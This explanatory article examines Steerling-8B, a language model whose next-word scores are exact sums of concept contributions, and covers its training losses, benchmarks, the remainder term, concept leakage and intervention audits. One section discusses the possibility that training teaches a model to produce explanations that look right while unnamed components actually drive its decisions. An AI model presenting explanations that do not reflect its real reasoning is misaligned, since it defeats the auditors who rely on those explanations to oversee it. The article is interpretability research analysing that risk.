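Nobody can list the interactions in a large language model term by term. The company Guide Labs tried a compromise in Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters whose weights it released in February 2026. The model is an ordinary deep network up to its last step, which computes the score of each possible next word as an exact sum of contributions from concepts, many of which have names, such as "academic and commercial publishing". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and its results. An auditor can see from the sum how much each concept added to a word's score, but not how the text produced the strength of each concept.

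### The concept layer step by step

Steerling-8B writes text in blocks of 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each block starts as 64 blanks, and the model fills them in one at a time. For each blank, a transformer with 32 layers computes an internal state $h$, a list of 4,096 numbers. In an ordinary language model, the score of a candidate token $y$ is $h^\top W_y$, where $W_y$ is a stored list of 4,096 weights. Steerling-8B has a concept layer just before this multiplication:

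1. One small network reads $h$ and gives each of 33,732 *known* concepts a strength $k_i$ between 0 and 1. Another gives each of 101,196 *unknown* concepts a strength $u_j$.
2. Every concept has a stored direction of 4,096 numbers, $K_i$ or $U_j$. The layer multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results:

$$\hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j$$

3. The layer computes the remainder, $\varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$.
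4. It adds the three parts together and multiplies by the token's weights:

$$\text{score of } y = s_{\text{known}} + s_{\text{unknown}} + s_{\text{remainder}}$$

where $s_{\text{known}} = \hat{k}^\top W_y$, and the other two terms come from $\hat{u}$ and $\varepsilon$ in the same way.

Known concept $i$ therefore contributes exactly $k_i K_i^\top W_y$ to the score. After the second stage of training, only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones contribute at each position, so an auditor has at most 160 contributions to read. The model's last step, which adds up these contributions, is a GAM whose inputs are concept strengths and whose curves are straight lines.

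The known concepts came from an automated process in which a language model tagged 44 million passages with short descriptions, and Guide Labs grouped about 500 million tags into the final list. A smaller model then labelled the whole training text, about 11 billion passages. The unknown concepts have no labels, so Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* identifies them after training by the words that each direction makes most likely.

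### What the four losses reward

Training adjusts the transformer and the concept layer together to reduce a sum of four losses. The main one is the usual language-modeling loss, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to the correct token.

The concept loss compares the strengths of the known concepts with the labels. A label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, but not at which word. Training therefore combines the strengths at all the blanks $t$ in the passage:

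$$k_i^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{i,t})$$

For example, strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 combine to $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.784$. The loss is low if this number is close to 1 for labelled concepts and close to 0 for the others.

A third loss trains the unknown concepts to supply whatever the labelled ones leave out:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \big\|\hat{u} - (h - \hat{k}^{\text{label}})\big\|^2$$

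where $\hat{k}^{\text{label}}$ is the sum of the directions of the concepts in the labels. The unknown concepts are thus a kind of remainder too, except that it comes divided into parts.

The last loss penalises covariance between the numbers in $\hat{k}$ and those in $\hat{u}$, so that the two parts do not duplicate each other. Like the penalty on correlated curves in a NAM, it can miss nonlinear dependence.

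### What "inherently interpretable" means here

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable, with respect to one kind of explanation, if its training makes five conditions hold:

1. *Nativeness*: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. *Agreement*: the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention on the score to within a tolerance $\xi$.
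3. *Validity*: training prepared the model for such interventions.
4. *Interpretation*: the description of each variable is accurate.
5. *Coverage*: the variables account for at least a fraction $\zeta$ of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

They "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". The guarantee covers only specified questions, such as which concepts contributed to a word.

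The algebra of the concept layer guarantees the first two conditions for edits made inside that layer, with a tolerance of zero. The other three conditions depend on evidence. The definition also doesn't fix the threshold $\zeta$, so a model whose concepts contributed only a tenth of each prediction could qualify if its builder set $\zeta$ that low.

### Performance and the interpretability measures

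Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests. Six open models of similar size, built with 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%, with a mean of 57.8%. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests. Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six tests, while five other models averaged 45.4%. These comparisons do not show how much of the gap is due to the concept layer, because the models also differ in their training data and in how they generate text.

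A cleaner experiment compared the same networks trained with and without the layer, at many sizes. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the layer makes performance worse by a small amount that does not grow with scale. The layer made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and 4% in Steerling-8B, and the small models' surplus of concept parameters makes the fitted curves harder to interpret. For ordinary left-to-right models, the curves predict that unlimited training could lower the loss to 1.857 without the layer and 1.193 with it. Taken literally, these figures mean that the layer would improve very large models, but Madsen and colleagues point out that the small models started at a disadvantage, which makes later progress look steeper. The evidence that the layer does only modest harm is therefore much stronger within the tested range than for the largest models in use today.

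They also tracked four measures of interpretability. *Concept contribution* is the share of the score that comes from the concepts and not from the remainder. For *concept alignment*, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well the words that a known concept favours match its name. These are the results for Steerling-8B:

| Measure | After first training stage | After second stage | After instruction tuning |
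|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Concept alignment (higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Dependence between known and unknown parts (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

In the smaller models, all four measures improved with more computation. Training directly optimizes for low dependence and low concept loss, so some improvement in those two is unsurprising. Two fits to the same data give different limits for concept contribution. One levels off at 1.000, meaning that the remainder would eventually vanish, and the other at 0.864, slightly below what Steerling-8B has already reached.

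The concept loss looks small because it is averaged over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given passage. If a passage had 15 labels, even a model that gave every concept the same probability, 15 in 33,732, would have a loss of about 0.004.

Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives a more informative figure for concept detection, an AUC of 96.2% on new text. This means a passage with a concept usually gets a higher strength for that concept than a passage without it. For rare concepts, this still allows many false alarms. If a concept occurs in 100 of 100,000 passages, a detector with this AUC might catch 89 of the 100 while wrongly flagging about 10,000 others, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), an earlier design post, reports that detection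 was about equally good across model sizes.

The labels come from a model, so the AUC measures agreement with that model. Madsen and colleagues checked the concepts' names in a small study where people rated how well a name fitted a group of characteristic words. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. This supports the names as descriptions of the word groups, but it doesn't show that the trained network uses each concept in the same sense.

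### An exact sum is possible for any internal state

The remainder is by definition whatever the concepts leave over, so the three parts always add up to $h$. They would do so even if the concepts were nonsense. Take an internal state with two numbers, $h = (3, 1)$, and a token with weights $(2, 1)$, which gives a score of $2 \times 3 + 1 \times 1 = 7$. Here are two ways to split it:

| | Sensible concepts | Contribution | Random concepts | Contribution |
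|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | (2, 0) | 4 | (−1, 2) | 0 |
| Unknown | (0.5, 1) | 2 | (0, −3) | −3 |
| Remainder | (0.5, 0) | 1 | (4, 2) | 10 |
| Total | (3, 1) | 7 | (3, 1) | 7 |

Both splits are exact, so exactness is not evidence that the concepts are the right ones. Anyone could add such a layer to a finished language model without changing its outputs. Steerling-8B differs in that its training gave the concepts labels and pushed the remainder to be small.

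The effect of editing a concept also depends on whether the program calculates the remainder before or after the edit. The diagram of Steerling-8B in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) shows that the layer first removes the concepts from the state to get the remainder, then adds them back. Suppose an auditor sets the known part in the sensible split to zero. If the remainder keeps its old value, the score falls from 7 to 3, as expected from the sum. If the program recalculates the remainder after the edit, the remainder's contribution rises from 1 to 5 and the score stays at 7. An auditor who finds that an edit has no effect should first check whether the remainder was recalculated.

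The split among individual concepts is not unique either. The state has only 4,096 numbers but there are 33,732 known directions, so some directions must be combinations of others. If the direction for "medicine" were the sum of those for "biology" and "hospitals", a strength of 0.5 for "medicine" would have the same effect as 0.5 for each of the other two. There is even more redundancy among the unknown concepts, because Guide Labs built their 101,196 directions from just 256 basic ones to save memory. The limit on active concepts reduces this ambiguity but does not guarantee a unique split. As with concurvity in a GAM, the contributions describe exactly what the layer computed, but a different set could have produced the same score.

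### How much runs through the named concepts

In its release announcement, Guide Labs reports that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concept layer, and presents this as a sign that predictions flow through concepts. Madsen and colleagues give the formula for this share:

$$\frac{|s_{\text{known}}| + |s_{\text{unknown}}|}{|s_{\text{known}}| + |s_{\text{unknown}}| + |s_{\text{remainder}}|}$$

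The unknown concepts count towards it in full. The absolute values can also hide a cancellation, as in this made-up choice between two tokens:

| | Known | Unknown | Remainder | Score | Concept contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | +10 | −10 | +2 | +2 | 91% |
| Token B | +10 | −10 | −1 | −1 | 95% |

The model scores token A 3 points higher than token B, which makes A about 20 times as likely. This difference comes entirely from the remainder, although the concepts receive more than 90% of the credit. A contribution that is equal for all tokens does not affect the choice. An auditor should therefore decompose the difference between two tokens' scores, here +3, instead of each score separately.

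The 84% does not measure how much the known concepts contribute alone. In one of Madsen and colleagues' experiments, compressing the unknown directions in a smaller model while leaving the known ones alone reduced concept contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80, which suggests that the unknown concepts matter a great deal. An auditor can measure the known share with a notebook in Guide Labs' published code, which splits each predicted token's score into known, unknown and remainder parts. That share, calculated on score differences and on the kind of text that matters for the audit, would be much more useful than the 84%.

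Removing a part of the model and measuring the effect is a stronger test. According to the release announcement, removing the remainder from the finished model had only a small effect on several standard tests. Madsen and colleagues also trained a smaller model without a remainder, and it did clearly worse. It scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a test with four answers per question, compared with 36% for the version with a remainder. Guessing gives 25%, so training without the remainder removed nearly half of the advantage over chance.

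The two results are compatible. Guide Labs randomly switched off the remainder during training, so the model was also trained to work without it. But multiple-choice tests may not need the information in the remainder, and an audit may concern the unusual cases that do need it. The original design of December 2025 had no remainder, so every prediction had to go through concepts. Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder because removing it reduced performance too much. Neither experiment also removed the unknown concepts, so neither shows what the model can do with named concepts alone.

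### Interactions that happen before the sum

The concept layer adds up strengths that a 32-layer transformer has already computed from the whole text. Words can interact in any way inside the transformer, and the sum will not show these interactions.

Suppose a patient's message might mention two drugs that are dangerous together. The concept "medical danger" has a strength of 0.9 if the message mentions both and 0.1 otherwise. If the concept contributes 5 points to the token "warning" at full strength, it contributes 4.5 with both drugs and 0.5 in the other three cases. The four-point difference is $4.5 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.5 = 4.0$, a strong interaction. For a message that mentions both drugs, the list of contributions shows this interaction only as the single entry "medical danger: +4.5", and it would show the same entry if one drug name were enough to raise the concept to 0.9.

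Steerling-8B also has a method for crediting individual words in the prompt. Madsen and colleagues define a word's effect as the drop in the score when a blank replaces it. In the example, blanking either drug lowers the score by 4.0. Two words that each added 4.0 independently would produce the same drops, so we cannot tell joint effects from separate ones using these numbers.

Blanking two words at once, as well as each one alone, can reveal an interaction between them. This is the four-point test from the audit of tabular models, with blanks in place of swapped values. It suits Steerling-8B unusually well because that model's training constantly included text with blanks, while many other language models were never trained with a comparable signal for a missing word. The test still covers only the prompts and words that the auditor tries.

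### Concept leakage

A named concept can also carry information not reflected in its name, which is called *concept leakage*. Madsen and colleagues describe a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Suppose its strength is 0.8 in passages about men and 0.6 in otherwise similar passages about women, and at full strength it adds 2 points to the token "he". It then contributes 1.6 points in the passages about men and 1.2 in those about women. Both contributions are exact and labelled "sports", even though the difference between them comes from gender. A postcode can stand in for ethnicity in a lending model in the same way.

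Leakage is hard to prevent because a strength is a number, which can carry much more than whether a concept is present, and any extra detail that helps predict the next word lowers the main loss. The main countermeasure is *teacher forcing*, which replaces the predicted strengths with the labels during part of training. The labels are 0 or 1, so they cannot distinguish men from women. Training used the labels every time at the start and half the time by the end of the first stage. This share fell to zero during the second stage because no labels are available when people use the model.

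In one experiment, Madsen and colleagues let the share of teacher forcing fall to zero during the first training stage of a smaller model, and its concept alignment stalled near 2.6 instead of rising to about 3.7. In Steerling-8B, the share reached zero later and alignment did not fall, so the early supervision may have had a lasting effect.

The unknown concepts and the remainder also make leakage less likely, since they can carry the extra information instead. But none of the four measures tests for leakage directly. Alignment compares a concept's name with the words its direction makes more likely, whereas leakage can occur entirely in the strengths. An auditor could compare the strength of "sports" in passages that differ only in the gender of the people described. If the strengths differ, the auditor can set them to the same value and see whether the predicted words change.

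### Can training make explanations merely look right?

A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises a more general objection. A model rewarded in training for explanations that match human labels may learn to produce them even when the attributed concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. For example, a "violence" concept could become strong in violent passages, which satisfies the concept loss, while unknown concepts determine the next words.

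The objection is wrong if taken literally, because a known concept with a nonzero strength changes the score of every token whose weights are not at right angles to its direction, and the formula gives the size of the change. But the change could be too small to matter, and the labels could still be a poor guide to what determines the decision.

Ismail and colleagues' design post offers one piece of evidence against this. Simple classifiers detected labelled concepts better when trained on the concept part of the state than when trained on the rest. However, a gap such as 0.95 against 0.90 would leave nearly as much information outside the concept part as in it. Madsen and colleagues warn that such classifiers show what information is present, not whether the model uses it.

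Interventions are a better test. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) demonstrates a two-stage audit. The second stage bears on the objection in the forum post, though the paper does not address the post itself. In that stage, the company suppressed concepts that were active in harmful answers, or copied in the concept pattern of the sentence "I cannot help with that". The share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer fell from 80% to 29%.

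This is good evidence that the concept strengths together control the output. It is weaker evidence that the concepts are named correctly, because copying the pattern of a refusal would produce a refusal even if every name were wrong. Guide Labs compared the result with the unaltered model and with another model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples. Neither comparison shows whether changing randomly chosen concepts would have worked as well, or how often the altered model refuses harmless requests.

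The first stage of the audit retrieves training passages similar to the output. For a text on making smoke bombs, the retrieved passages could help an auditor find dangerous material in the training data. But for a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, the results included a passage about changing culture through language. The company says such passages shaped the output, whereas Madsen and colleagues state that their method measures similarity, not causation.

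Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, ran the missing comparison with random concepts. They gave Steerling-8B 400 short medical cases, 144 of which described a hazard that needed urgent action. On the 200 cases written by a doctor, the model missed 85 hazards and caught 47. Basu and colleagues then changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard:

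| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

The hazard concepts did no better than random ones. Setting them to zero should not correct any missed hazards, so the changes look like general disturbance.

The finding that 99.92% of concept strengths were below 0.01 does not show that the known concepts contribute very little to the internal state, as Basu and colleagues infer. The other 0.08% of 33,732 concepts is about 27 per position, close to the 32 that the design allows, and those few could still have large effects. The test also made it difficult to detect whether the concepts control the output, because the model barely distinguished hazardous cases from harmless ones even before its concepts were changed. It raised an alarm in 35% of the hazardous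 cases and 30% of the harmless ones. The results show that a concept with a relevant name may not have a relevant effect, but they do not measure how much the named concepts usually contribute.

Madsen and colleagues' own tests of steering were mixed. They added a concept's direction to the transformer's earlier layers, then had a language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. After the first training stage, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them. The second stage included practice with such changes:

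| Method | Concept present | Text quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt, first stage | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, first stage | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, second stage | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering produced more of the concept than asking the model for it did, but it considerably lowered the quality of the output. Its effect is also harder to predict than the effect of editing the concept layer, because the change passes through more transformer layers before it affects the output.

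Even an edit in the concept layer has effects that the concept's name does not suggest, because each direction raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted the concept "academic and commercial publishing", the scores of unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" rose. They therefore changed the method to lower only the tokens the concept favours. An auditor who read only the concept's top ten words would not have noticed the unrelated tokens.

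### Other sums, and interactions in ordinary models

Other readable language models, which Gao and colleagues surveyed in 2026, use different building blocks. Madsen and colleagues describe two of them. Backpack models attach several "sense" vectors to each word instead of using a list of named concepts. PRISM, an earlier Guide Labs design, builds each prediction from a small number of prototypes, each representing a group of similar training examples. Prototypes let the auditor inspect actual passages instead of relying on a concept's description, which may be incomplete. In both designs, the auditor still has to ask how the text determines each part's weight.

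SPEX and ProxySPEX, two methods from 2025, look for interactions among the words themselves and need no special architecture. Like TabDistill, they hide parts of the input and fit a sum with few interaction terms to the changes in the model's output. *Faithfulness* here means how well the fitted sum predicts the model's output when other parts of the same prompt are hidden.

SPEX can handle prompts with about 1,000 parts, and the SPEX paper reports up to 20% better faithfulness than methods that score each part separately. ProxySPEX fits boosted trees to the outputs, then reads the interactions from the trees. The ProxySPEX paper reports a similar 20% advantage over separate scoring, with about a tenth as many runs of the language model as SPEX. If the separate scores account for 50% of the variation in the output, a 20% improvement raises this to 60%, which still leaves 40% unexplained.

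These methods can reveal the interaction between the two drug names, which Steerling-8B's sum of concepts leaves out. But their formulas are approximations and apply to one prompt at a time. ProxySPEX also assumes that large interactions usually come with smaller ones among the same words, so it may miss a pure parity, for the same reason that ordinary decision trees do. An auditor could also use these methods to explain a concept's strength in Steerling-8B. The fitted formula would show which words combine to activate the concept in that prompt, and the concept layer would show exactly how much the concept adds to each token.
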